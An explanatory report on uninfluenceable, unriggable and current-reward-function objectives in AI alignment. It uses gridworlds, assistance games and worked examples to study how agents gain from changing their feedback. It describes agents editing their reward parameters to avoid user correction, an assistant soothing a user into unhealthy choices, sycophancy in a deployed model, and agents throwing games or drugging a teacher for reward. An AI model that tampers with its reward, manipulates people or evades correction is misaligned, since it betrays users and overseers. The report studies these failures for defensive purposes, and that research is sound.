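# Uninfluenceable and Current-Reward-Function Objectives, and Whether They Need a Fixed Human Value

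## Background: reward, human feedback and causal influence diagrams

Many AI systems learn from people who rate their answers or click on their recommendations. Training adjusts the system to score higher on this feedback. It can raise its score by doing its work better or by changing the people who give the feedback, for instance by making them easier to please. Uninfluenceable objectives and current-reward-function objectives are formal designs that aim to remove any benefit to the system from changing people. They score outcomes by a standard that the system's actions cannot change: a hidden true standard in the person, the standard in force at the moment of decision, or the standard the person would have had without the system's interference. Researchers disagree about whether people have a value definite and fixed enough to serve as this standard, and about how much the designs depend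 on it.

### States, actions and rewards

The designs come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. A standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

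*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a gridworld, a toy environment made of tiles. The grid contains rocks and diamonds, which the agent pushes by walking into them. Some tiles form a goal area. At each step the reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there, so the best policy brings the diamonds in and leaves the rocks outside.

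The model assumes that someone has chosen the rewards well, so that collecting reward amounts to doing the task. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption. They separate the intended reward function, which would reward the task the user has in mind, from the implemented reward function, whose output the agent actually receives.

A commercial chat assistant shows how the two can differ. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains a language model by giving it a prompt, rating its responses with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and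 fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

This was a failure of the implemented reward, but a fairly mild one for the purposes of this report. User feedback already favoured agreeable answers, so the model could score well without changing any user. Everitt and colleagues call this "gaming" and reserve "tampering" for cases where the agent influences the reward process itself.

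### A grid in which the agent can edit its reward

To study tampering, they add three special tiles to the rocks-and-diamonds world. Two of them hold the reward parameters, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and the implemented reward at each step is

reward = (diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area).

Whenever the agent stands on a parameter tile, that parameter toggles between −1 and +1. The third tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the parameters change to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The starting values wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. The designers hope that the agent will visit the user, have the parameters corrected and then gather diamonds.

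The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. These counts determine the reward per step under each setting once the agent has arranged the objects to suit that setting.

| Parameter setting | Best contents of the goal area | Reward the agent receives | Reward by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| After a visit to the user (rocks −1, diamonds +1) | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
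| Both at +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |

If it has enough steps to make the detour worthwhile, a standard agent therefore sets both tiles to +1 and collects everything. Of the three options, accepting the user's correction gives the agent the least reward, even though it is the only good option under the reward the designers intended.

The result also appears in training. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report experiments on an earlier version of the grid, in which the agent could push around words that spelled out the reward rule. A standard agent quickly learned that changing the rule increased its reward. It collected more reward than an agent that left the words alone, but did much worse at gathering diamonds.

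In this example, stepping onto a parameter tile counts as tampering only because the designers have decided that those tiles are a reward function and that the agent should neither touch them nor walk around the user. Without that interpretation, the same grid would be a puzzle game with three unusual tiles, and the agent would have solved it.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

This kind of case-by-case arithmetic works for small grids. For larger problems, the same research group uses causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what in a decision problem. A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for the quantities it tries to maximize, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, is an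 information link that shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to make its user fit. The recommendation is the decision and fitness is the utility. Physical activity and the step count on a fitness tracker are chance nodes. Activity affects both the step count and fitness, and the recommendation affects fitness. A dotted arrow runs from the step count to the recommendation because the program observes the step count but not the activity.

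An agent has a control incentive over a variable when changing that variable is a means to more reward. The agent must be able to change the variable, and the change must raise the utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the resulting path rule in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. The arrows must lead from the agent's decision to the variable and, unless the variable is itself the utility, from there to the utility. More physical activity might well make the user fitter, but no arrow in this diagram leads from the recommendation to activity, so the program has no means of changing activity and therefore no control incentive over it.

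The formal definition behind the rule splits the agent's decision into two hypothetical copies. One affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has a control incentive over the variable if the first copy affects the utility.

If every path from a variable to the utility passes through an information link into one of the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. Someone who waters a lawn according to the weather forecast might want the forecast to be more accurate, but gains nothing from a forecast of rain as such, since the forecast affects the grass only through the watering. Several of the designs rely on this so that an agent can use human feedback as evidence without gaining anything from feedback of a particular kind.

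In the gridworld's diagram, the agent's first action can affect its later rewards through two kinds of path. One goes through the state of the grid, as when the agent earns reward by moving a diamond to the goal area. The other goes through the reward parameters, as when the agent steps on a tile that makes the same objects worth more reward. The user benefits from the first kind but rarely from the second. Each design changes the diagram so that the agent no longer gains anything through the reward parameters. Later sections describe how each design does this and how its agent behaves in the grid.

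A diagram can rule out an incentive, but it cannot prove that one exists. If there is no path from a variable to the utility, changing the variable cannot affect the utility, whatever the probabilities are. An arrow only permits dependence, and the probabilities behind it may be such that changing the first variable has no effect on the second. Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors mention one such exception: if the implemented reward function already gives the maximum reward to every state, the path through the parameters remains in the diagram, but the agent could gain nothing by editing them. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which introduced the formal definition, proves that the path rule is sound and complete. This means that a missing path excludes the incentive in every model that fits the diagram, and that if a path is present, at least one such model contains the incentive.

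The guarantee depends on the diagram being accurate. If a modeller leaves out an arrow for a real causal effect, the rule will indicate no incentive to control a variable that the agent can exploit. The single-decision rule can also mislead when several learning components adapt to one another. In the common actor-critic set-up, the actor chooses actions and the critic grades them. The actor can behave as if it were trying to control the world for reward even though the rule indicates no such incentive.

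### From a tile to a person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. However, the assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging good habits. It therefore scores highest by calming her down and supporting her requests for fast food, which leaves her sincerely satisfied.

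The diagram for this case has the same structure as the gridworld's. One path leads from the assistant's conduct through Alice's diet and health to her satisfaction. Another leads through her concern about her health, which takes the place of the parameter tile. The case is invented, but it shows what such an objective would reward. There is less evidence from deployed systems. Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's suggestion that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state to get more "likes", which they label a hypothesis.

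The grid's designers specified the correct reward function, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and stored it in the user tile, but nobody has specified Alice's. She might find the outcome horrifying at the start, yet she approves of it at the end. We need to know which reward function is "hers" before we can design an objective that protects it from the assistant. Carroll and colleagues let the person's reward function change within the model, while others keep a single true one.

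### What "a fixed value" can mean

The phrase "the human has a fixed value" covers three claims:

- A definite value exists: at a given time there is a fact about which reward function is the person's.
- The value does not change: the same function is the person's next month and next year.
- The agent cannot change it: whatever the agent does, the function stays as it would otherwise have been.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false, which the single word "fixed" obscures. Alice might have a definite attitude to food each day but a different one every year, because she grows older and no assistant could affect the change. Then the first and third claims hold and the second fails. Or she might keep the same attitude all her life only because nobody tries to wear it down. Her value would not change, but an assistant could change it.

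Of the three, only the claim that the agent cannot change the value bears directly on the path rule. The agent has no incentive to control a value that drifts by itself, with no arrow from the agent's decision, but it may have a control incentive over a value that has never moved if there is such an arrow. The other two claims concern whether there is a right function to score with and whether one function can serve for the whole period.

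Much technical work assumes that human values do not change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies two ways in which alignment methods, the techniques for making AI systems act as people want, make this assumption. They may treat a particular set of values as a permanent target, or a personalised assistant may treat the preferences it currently infers for its user as the target. Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors state that their own analysis is limited to a fixed, intended task.

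There is evidence that people's answers, at least, are not fixed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in such features as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The study analysed 404 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session. For each of these cases, the study measured the share of a participant's answers that differed from their own more frequent answer. The average was between 6% and 20%, depending on the case, and was higher when each patient had some advantages over the other. Someone who always gave the same answer would score zero, while someone who flipped a coin would score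 about 35% on average rather than 50%, because each case came up only six to ten times and one answer would usually be more frequent by chance.

It is harder to say what changed. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Random slips of attention around a settled view would be compatible with all three claims, but they alone should not produce this pattern, since they would reduce agreement as much after a day as after a week. The study found no single mechanism. Some participants came to use fewer of the patients' features over time, while others seemed to answer more erratically. For the hardest cases, the answers are not enough to tell whether a person has a weak but definite preference or has none until asked. The results count against the claim that the value does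 not change, at least for some people, but they do not settle whether a definite value exists.

No AI system was trying to sway these participants, so the study has no bearing on whether an agent could. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) assumes that interacting with an intelligent system can change what people are inclined or able to want, either by intention or as a by-product of optimisation. Its example is a recommender tuned for immediate enjoyment, which may serve ever shorter and more stimulating material until its users lose patience for anything long. Like Alice's story, this is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a designer has to argue for the third claim separately for each person and system.

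Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors sort the ways of closing the unwanted path into two approaches. An agent can judge the future by the present version of whatever it might otherwise alter, such as the reward function in force now, or it can aim at a latent variable, a quantity that it never observes directly and cannot affect. They class both the hidden true reward function and the one the person would have had without interference as latent. Aiming at a hidden true function seems to require that the person already has a definite value that the agent cannot change, while using the present reward function seems to require only that one is in force today. The question for each design is which of the three claims it needs, and what its agent does when that claim is false of a person.

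## First view: the agent should learn a fixed value it cannot change

On the first view, a person has a definite value before the agent acts, and the agent's task is to serve that value without knowing what it is. What the person says, clicks or does is evidence about the value, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the weather.

### The case for a hidden fact

The main attraction of this view is that it explains how an instruction can be mistaken. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Calling the wish a mistake implies that Midas wanted something it failed to express. If a person's value were whatever they said last, no instruction could be wrong. The same applies to Alice, whose assistant soothes her worries about her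 health until she asks for fast food. An agent that treats both her early and late requests as evidence of her value can take into account that she made the late ones after it had soothed her.

The view also lets the agent serve a person's wants without sharing them. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could infer that coffee is rewarding and start pursuing coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead give the robot a single permanent objective, to maximise the person's reward. Learning about the coffee only makes the robot better at pursuing that objective.

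Commenters on the blog post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* disagree about whether such a value exists before the agent arrives. One argues that people's values are already implicit in the algorithm that the brain runs, which causally precedes behaviour. Several sets of values might fit the same algorithm, but some fit more naturally, and a preference for simple explanations should pick those out. The commenter adds that if values appeared only at the end of a long process of reflection, nobody would have a reason to care how it turned out unless they already valued the result.

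Another commenter accepts this for what they call narrow values, such as having a nice time or staying in control of one's AI systems, but not for preferences about the long-run future of the universe. Those preferences become coherent only through reflection, so they probably do not exist at the start in enough detail to act on. If that is right, the view is better suited to an assistant that does everyday tasks, such as booking restaurants, than to one that plans a civilisation's future.

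### Direct learning

Everitt and colleagues call the simplest version of this design direct learning. Their diagram has a node for the intended reward function, with arrows to every reward and to all the data the user provides, but no node for an implemented reward function. The agent's actions can affect the state of the world and the data but not the intended reward function, so in this design the agent cannot tamper with the function that scores it.

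The agent chooses its actions as follows:

1. The designer supplies a prior, which gives the initial probability of each candidate reward function, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of any data under each candidate, given what the agent has done.
2. For each policy it considers, the agent simulates possible futures, including the data that the user would provide in them.
3. For each simulated future, the agent applies Bayes' rule to all the data, past and simulated. The probability of a candidate is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the data under it.
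4. The agent scores that future by every candidate, weights the scores by these probabilities, and picks the policy with the highest expected total.

The third step is easy to get wrong. A programmer might have the agent form its best estimate from the data so far and score every simulated future with that estimate. Such an agent would leave its future learning out of its plans, so it would have no reason to ask the user anything.

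It remains possible that the agent gains by influencing the data. Everitt and colleagues rule out the harmful reasons for doing so with three assumptions:

- The data are private to the agent, so they affect the world only through what the agent does in response. A public review breaks this assumption, because other people read it and act on it.
- The intended reward function has no effect of its own on what happens next in the world. Alice breaks this one if she acts on her values by throwing out the biscuits.
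- Rewards do not depend on the data. A person who finds a question humiliating to answer breaks this one, because giving the answer is itself bad for them.

Under the first and third assumptions, every path from the data to a reward runs through one of the agent's later actions. The path rule then implies that the agent can gain from influencing the data only by making them more informative. Under the second assumption, the data are informative only about the intended reward function. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one answer from the user to another, and the only reason it could have to interfere is to make the answer more informative about that function.

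In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy walks to the user tile as soon as it can, learns that diamonds count, and gathers the diamond. It gains nothing by toggling the parameter tiles, because the numbers on them no longer determine its score. If the designers added an unreliable source of data, the agent would not update on it.

An agent can learn about its user's preferences in a way that is bad for the user. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The three assumptions permit this, and only the intended reward function could penalize it.

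### A game with a shared payoff

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is the best-known instance of direct learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who is assumed to be maximising it. The cooperative version is a game between a human and a robot. The game begins with a random draw of the initial state and a parameter θ that determines the human's reward function. Only the human sees θ. Both players then act, observe each other's actions, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ, because some optimal pair of policies uses nothing else.

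One of their examples involves paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The reward is

θ × (paperclips) + (1 − θ) × (staples),

with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. The robot begins with every θ equally likely and sees two staples. It now knows that θ lies below 1/3, with an average of 1/6, so it expects a reward of 75 from 90 staples, 50 from an even split and 15 from 90 paperclips. It makes the staples. If it had somehow tricked a lover of paperclips into making staples, it would have made the wrong product and received the lower reward.

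Because the human and the robot share the same reward, the human has a reason to teach. A human with θ = 0.49 who looked only at the immediate reward would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each item, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, for a total reward of 46.92, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, for a total of 51. In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a human who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 1/2.

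The game does not quite satisfy the assumptions behind direct learning. The robot uses the human's actions as evidence, but those actions also change the world and affect the reward, so the robot can gain by getting the human to take useful actions as well as informative ones. The robot still judges usefulness by the human's θ, which it cannot change.

Researchers have taken these games beyond toy examples. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), an algorithm called AssistanceZero gave effective help in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

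The person's value need not stay the same throughout, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' description of θ as "static reward parameters" suggests that it must. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the human's preference change from round to round, provided that nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. The hidden fact is then the whole sequence. The paper gives efficient algorithms for the human and the assistant whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture about computation is false.

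They also prove that this kind of guarantee fails if preferences can respond to play. Suppose a game has three possible preferences, the human can send one of two signals, and the pair scores a point when the assistant names the right preference. In hindsight, the pair could have scored in at least two-thirds of rounds by ignoring the rarest preference and giving each of the others its own signal. During play, the two choose independently, so there is always some preference that they match at most half the time. An adversary who knows their strategies can choose such a preference every round. The pair then falls short of the hindsight score by at least one-sixth of a point per round, however long it learns. Real people are not adversaries, so the proof does not show that an assistant must fail with someone it can influence. But the guarantee covers preferences that drift, not ones that react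 to the assistant. The word "fixed" combines several claims, and the view does not need the claim that the value never changes.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

Direct learning builds the hidden fact into the agent from the start. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) instead begin with any rule for arriving at a reward function and ask whether an agent following it is learning a fact.

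In their model, the agent acts and observes for a set number of turns, which produces a complete history h. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history. A learning process is any rule that assigns probabilities P(R | h) to reward functions once the history is complete. Both "ask the user" and "write down whichever reward function is easiest and adopt it" are such rules.

An environment μ specifies how the world responds to whatever the agent might do. The agent has a prior over environments, which it updates to P(μ | h) as it observes. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities P(R | μ), which depend only on the environment, such that for every reward function and every history

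P(R | h) = the sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The agent's actions help it find out which environment it is in, but they do not affect which reward function goes with that environment. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, which gives an earlier version of the definition, says more simply that what the agent learns depends only on some outside fact it does not control.

The weaker condition concerns averages. After a history h, the expected reward function is

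e(h) = the sum over all R of P(R | h) × R,

which scores each outcome by the weighted average of the candidates' scores. Let h′ be the history so far and π the agent's policy from then on. The process is unriggable if, for every h′,

the sum over all h of P(h | h′, π) × e(h)

is the same whatever π is. An agent with an unriggable process can choose how much to learn, but it cannot expect to push the result in a direction of its choosing. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduces the paper, links this to a familiar rule about evidence. If you expect a test to leave you more confident on average, you should be more confident already.

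Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever the agent plans to do, it expects its future beliefs about the environment to average out to its current belief. If the reward function depends only on the environment, the agent's plans cannot change the average reward function either.

The definitions do not always match intuition. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that must find out whether humans prefer cake or death by asking one of two guards, a truth-teller and a liar. If the AI picks a guard at random, asks at once and accepts the answer, it has a proper learning process even though the answer may be a lie, because the reply depends on facts that were already settled: which guard it asked and what humans prefer. A more careful AI might first work out which guard is honest, and ask and commit only once it is sure. The AI can manipulate that process. If death is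 easier to supply and the honest guard seems likely to say "cake", the AI can stop investigating just short of certainty, or seize the guard and force the other answer.

Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned the right fact or that it will leave people alone. A commenter on the same post considers a process that always returns one reward function, which counts how often the human teacher smiles. The function never changes, so nobody can influence which one the agent learns. But the agent can still increase its reward by injecting the teacher with drugs that cause smiling. The definition only rules out influence over which reward function is learned, so the person is safe only if that function doesn't reward altering them.

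### Two parents and three priors

The running example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* is a child who asks a parent what career to pursue. The child can ask only one parent, the mother or the father, and adopts the reward function B if the answer is "banker" and D if it is "doctor". Banking is easier to do well at, so the child gets a reward of 10 under B and 1 under D, whichever parent it asks. There are four possible environments, one for each pair of answers the parents could give. The rule for adopting a reward function stays the same, and only the child's prior over the environments varies.

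| What the child believes beforehand | Expected function after asking the mother | Expected function after asking the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | ½B + ½D | ½B + ½D | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | ½B + ½D | ½B + ½D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | B | D | Riggable |

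When the parents agree, there is a fact to learn. The child lives either in a world where both parents say "banker" and B is the right function, or in one where both say "doctor" and D is the right function. The child can find out which by asking either parent.

When the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking. Choosing which parent to ask determines the career, so a child who wants the larger reward asks the mother.

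In the middle case, which is the hardest to understand, the child cannot steer the answer, because each parent is equally likely to give either one. But no fixed reward function determines the answers. If one did, it would have to account for both answers in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

- If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", two worlds remain equally likely: the one where both parents say "banker" and the one where only she does. The child is now certain of B. An average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both are 1, so B must be the right function in the world where the parents disagree.
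- If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", two worlds again remain equally likely: the one where both say "doctor" and the same world of disagreement. The child is now certain of D, so D must be the right function in the world of disagreement.

They cannot both be right, so the process is influenceable. In that world, the child's question determines which function is correct, and nothing about the world determined it beforehand.

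A defender of the hidden fact can reply that the child's rule is at fault because it accepts any answer as final. The designer could instead make the mother's opinion the fact to be learned. The father's answer would then be evidence of her opinion only if the two parents tend to agree. This makes the process uninfluenceable, but so would choosing the father's opinion as the fact, or the opposite of the mother's. The definition of uninfluenceable gives the designer no basis for choosing among these.

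The same difficulty can arise with a single person. If Alice's answer would depend on whether she is asked in the morning or at night, or in a worried or cheerful tone, then asking her in different ways is like asking the two parents. An agent that accepts whichever answer it gets is learning a fixed fact only if those answers agree.

### Reversed learning and sacrificed reward

Making a process unriggable is not enough, though it stops the agent from pushing the expected result either way. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a game of chess. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. On heads it plays white and is rewarded if white wins. On tails it plays black and is rewarded if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Whether or not it swaps them, it has an even chance of getting each function, so the process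 is unriggable.

The agent gains by swapping because it is much easier to lose a game on purpose than to win one. After the swap, it is rewarded for white's failure if it plays white and for white's victory if it plays black, so it tries to lose, although the designers wanted it to try to win. The average reward function is the same as before, but the agent has changed which function goes with which side.

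Riggable processes allow worse behavior. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by one point under either reward function.

| | Score by B | Score by D | Function the child ends up with | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | D | 1 |

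Asking the father scores higher under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because its reward comes from whichever function it adopts, so it receives 9 if it asks the mother and 1 if it asks the father. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that the agent follows a policy that scores lower than some other available policy under every candidate reward function, whatever happens. In a small gridworld, they also trained agents that refused to ask when the answer would have been unwelcome.

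They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. A process is riggable exactly when someone could relabel its reward functions so that the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each function with another while preserving weighted averages, so it changes the functions but keeps the structure of the learning. A given riggable agent may therefore never make a sacrifice, but its way of learning does not rule one out.

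This is a strong argument against riggable learning, and it does not depend on what people value. If one policy is worse than another under every candidate reward function, the agent should not need to know which candidate is right to avoid the worse policy.

### The equivalence theorem

The example with four equally likely pairs of answers shows that an unriggable process need not be uninfluenceable. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that it always has an uninfluenceable equivalent. Given any unriggable process, one can construct another process, with its own set of environments and its own prior, such that:

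- the agent's predictions about what it will observe are the same;
- the expected reward function after every complete history is the same;
- the new process is uninfluenceable.

An agent that maximises expected reward responds only to the expected reward function, so the two processes lead to the same best behaviour.

For the child with four equally likely environments, Armstrong and colleagues keep the environments and assign each a new reward function:

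| Environment | Constructed reward function | Its value when B = 10 and D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "banker" | 3/2 B − 1/2 D | 14.5 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 1/2 B + 1/2 D | 5.5 |
| Mother "doctor", father "banker" | 1/2 B + 1/2 D | 5.5 |
| Both say "doctor" | 3/2 D − 1/2 B | −3.5 |

Suppose the mother says "banker". The child is then equally likely to be in the first environment or the second, and the average of their functions is

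½(3/2 B − 1/2 D) + ½(1/2 B + 1/2 D) = B,

just as under the original rule. In numbers, the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10. Suppose instead that the father says "doctor". The child is equally likely to be in the second environment or the fourth, and the average of 5.5 and −3.5 is 1, which is the value of D. The other two answers work out in the same way.

The odd fractions arise because the construction starts with the function the child expects before asking, ½B + ½D, and adds the shift that each possible question would cause in that environment, including the question the child does not ask. Hearing "banker" shifts the expectation by ½B − ½D, and hearing "doctor" shifts it by the opposite amount. If both parents would say "banker", the two shifts add up to B − D, which gives 3/2 B − 1/2 D. If the parents disagree, the shifts cancel, which leaves ½B + ½D.

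No parent holds the function 3/2 B − 1/2 D. It gives negative weight to success as a doctor, although no parent thinks that such success is bad. The function is there to produce the right averages. The theorem shows that the agent behaves as if some real value lay behind every unriggable process, but not that such a value exists.

Another option is to keep B and D and change the prior. If the prior is that the parents always agree, the child's original rule is already uninfluenceable. This prior assigns "banker" and "doctor" the same probabilities as the prior on which all four pairs of answers are equally likely. The two priors differ only about the other parent's answer, which the child never hears because it asks only one parent.

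The chess example works the same way. Suppose there are two equally likely environments. In one, the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the reward functions alone and tails if it swaps them. In the other, the results are reversed. The agent still sees heads half the time whatever it does, but the reward function now depends only on the environment. In the first environment the agent always gets the reward for white's victory, and in the second it never does. The learning process is now uninfluenceable, but the agent still swaps the reward functions and tries to lose. *Learning and manipulating learning* warns that the equivalence may need "impossible" environments, and an environment where the coin depends on the agent's choice may well be one. The formal condition protects against reversed learning only if the prior describes how the world actually works.

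### What connects the data to the value

For this view to describe a real person, some fact about them must determine the reward function independently of the agent's policy. The formal definition allows almost any fact to do this, including an opinion the mother formed years ago or a function that nobody holds. To call the fact the person's value, the designer has to say which fact it is and how it shows in the person's behavior.

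That second task belongs to the likelihood, which gives the probability of each answer or action under each candidate value. Agents can usually learn such connections from experience. For example, a program that predicts rain from cloud cover can compare its predictions with the rain that falls. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a direct learner cannot check the likelihood this way, because it never observes the intended reward function or the rewards that function gives. The designer therefore has to supply the likelihood, and no data from within the model can correct it.

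Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the likelihood from the assumption that people act more or less rationally on their values. A common version is the Boltzmann model, in which a person usually picks the better action but sometimes picks a worse one, with a probability that falls exponentially as the action's value drops. One parameter sets how reliable the person is assumed to be. At zero, the robot treats behaviour as random and learns nothing from it. At very high settings, it expects perfect choices, and it cannot tell apart the many different values that would produce the same behaviour. In simulated navigation tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best with a setting in between.

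The model can mislead in less obvious ways. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's reading of any one action depends on the whole policy it attributes to the human. If a human makes one paperclip and one staple to teach the robot, but the robot assumes the human is ignoring it, the robot will take θ to be exactly 1/2. That error is harmless, since the robot makes 50 of each anyway, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to depart from such assumptions regularly. The paper also guards against a known flaw in Boltzmann models, which count equivalent actions separately. If a menu lists the same soup under two names, the model predicts that people will order it more often, which leads to a wrong conclusion about their taste when they do not.

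The most serious gap concerns influence itself. Everitt and colleagues note that a model of rational behaviour does not describe data that the agent has tampered with, because the person who produced those data may not have been acting rationally on their values. An example with invented numbers shows how this can bring back the incentive that direct learning was meant to remove. Suppose Alice's assistant thinks it equally likely that she cares most about health or about comfort. If she asks for fast food, it raises the probability of comfort to 80%, and if she does not, it lowers it to 20%. It has also learned from experience that soothed users ask for fast food 80% of the time and other users 50% of the time. If it soothes her, the probability of comfort that it expects to reach is

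0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

If it leaves her alone, the figure is 50%. If the assistant can provide comfort more easily than health, it therefore has a reason to soothe her. The process is riggable because the assistant predicts her requests with one set of probabilities and interprets them with another, even though each step resembles ordinary learning from evidence. A consistent Bayesian agent would treat a request from a soothed user as weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on the link between Alice's requests and her value, which the designer has to get right in advance.

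The likelihood can also be wrong in the other direction. If it implies that a sincere correction is uninformative, the agent will ignore the correction. Armstrong and colleagues add that even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent", and that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants uninfluenceable learning therefore has to settle a great deal before switching the agent on.

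A better likelihood would not help if there were no true utility function for it to connect the data to. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes up the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them against each other. If Berlin is right, these designs are trying to estimate something that does not exist. *The Specification Trap* grants that they handle uncertainty better than other approaches, but it distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether the person has one. A direct learner can represent only the first kind, because it divides all its probability among candidate reward functions and leaves none for the possibility that the person has no such function.

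## Second view: judge outcomes by the reward function in force now

On the second view, the agent looks up the reward function in force at each step, predicts where its possible plans would lead, and scores every predicted future with that function. It uses no hidden reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation.

### Why the present function might be enough

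The design relies on the fact that an agent can only affect what comes after its action, and the reward function it is using was already in place. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might still benefit from a different present function, but it has no way to bring one about. The designer of a direct learner has to argue that nothing the agent does could alter the person's value, whereas here the same protection follows because no action can change the past.

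Suppose Alice's assistant works this way and she currently wants to be healthy. The assistant predicts that soothing her worries would leave her content with fast food. It scores that future with her current reward function, which gives weight to her health, so soothing her gets a low score. Her later contentment counts only as much as she values it now. The assistant does this without a prior over her possible values or a theory of how her requests reveal them.

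The agent needs what Everitt and colleagues call query access, meaning it can compute the reward for states it has only imagined. If a computer program produces the rewards, the designers can usually let the agent run that program, provided the program accepts the agent's own representation of the world as input.

A model that predicts rewards from past experience is not a safe substitute for the current reward function, although planning with either looks much the same. Suppose an agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid wanders over the parameter tiles a few times and receives unusually high rewards afterwards. A good predictor will learn that stepping on those tiles leads to high reward, and the agent will then plan to step on them. The current reward function gives no reward for changing the parameters, because it counts only rocks and diamonds at the present rates.

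### From self-rewriting programs to reward functions

The idea came out of research on programs that can rewrite themselves. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a problem solver that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that doing so now yields more utility than leaving the code alone. That code includes the utility function, which the machine may replace only with one that is provably better by the old function. In one example, the machine must find a short round trip through a network and earns 1 divided by the length of the trip. Switching to a function that gives every trip the highest score would gain nothing, because the old function would still score the trip by its length.

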